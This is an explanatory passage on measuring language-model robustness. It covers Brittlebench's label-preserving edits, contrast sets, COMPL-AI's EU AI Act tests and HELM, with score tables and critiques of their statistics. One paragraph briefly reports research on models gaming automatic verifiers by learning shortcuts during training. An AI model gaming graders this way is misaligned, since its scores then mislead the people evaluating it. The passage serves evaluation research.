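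A model can pass a test with label-preserving edits and fail one with label-changing edits. The opposite can also happen, when a model handles label-changing edits correctly but makes errors when the input contains a few typos.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures only sensitivity to label-preserving edits. It applies typos, extra spaces, irrelevant punctuation, added context and paraphrases to eight popular benchmarks. For each category of edit, the table gives the largest fall in accuracy from any single edit, in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

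| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Characters added around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Adding characters such as quotation marks around the prompt greatly reduced the smallest Llama model's performance but had little effect on the two commercial models. Changing individual words affected every model. Across six open models, a single type of edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases.

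These figures are somewhat pessimistic because each is the worst result from several edits and comes from a single run. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation in the models' answers. Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate when it reasoned in writing, but three of the most damaging edits still lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without reasoning.

Romanou and colleagues checked samples of the edits and found that 99.8% kept the information needed to answer. *Brittlebench* is therefore good evidence that harmless changes can affect a score. It cannot show whether a model would adjust its answer when the meaning changes, so a good result on it does not replace a contrast set.

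Invariance tests can also detect shortcuts that models learn from automatic graders during training. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* by renaming the objects in logic puzzles, because a general rule still works under new names but a list of the original examples does not.

### Contrast sets in standard test suites

Most popular benchmarks for large language models still score each question separately. Gupta and colleagues suggest making contrast sets for some of them, including MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A few general test suites already include the original contrast sets for BoolQ and IMDb, which are easy to score automatically because they have only two possible answers.

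COMPL-AI turns the requirements of the European Union's AI Act into tests for language models. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but does not specify how to measure robustness. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) uses five robustness tests, two of which are contrast sets. A third test edits MMLU questions without changing their correct answers, for example by adding spelling mistakes or paraphrasing, and measures how much a model's performance changes. The remaining two check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. The suite is not an official test of compliance with the Act.

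The table compares models' scores on the MMLU test with their scores on the contrast sets. Higher scores are better, and 1 is the maximum. The models are from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind current ones.

| Model | Edited MMLU questions | BoolQ contrast set | IMDb contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Yi-34B | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
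| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Mistral-7B and GPT-4 Turbo look about equally robust in the first column but differ clearly on the contrast sets, partly because a model can be stable without being accurate. Mistral-7B's contrast set scores are also too low to be ordinary accuracy on a two-answer task, where guessing gives about 50%. Either the scoring requires several right answers at once, or it counts badly formatted answers as wrong.

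The BoolQ scores are probably imprecise. All the published values are multiples of 1/60 after rounding, which suggests that the test used about 60 questions or sets. A score of 0.7 would then have a standard error of about 6 points. Guldimann and colleagues average the five tests into one robustness score, which hides most of the differences in the table. Claude 3 Opus received the second-highest average, 0.81, although it had no result on either contrast set.

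HELM, the broad test suite from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, uses the same two contrast sets, BoolQ and IMDb. Gupta and colleagues describe HELM's robustness tests as small automatic edits that preserve meaning, which is true of all of them except the contrast sets. Both sets have been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen the original examples and the edited versions during pretraining. A high score on them is therefore weaker evidence now than when they first appeared.
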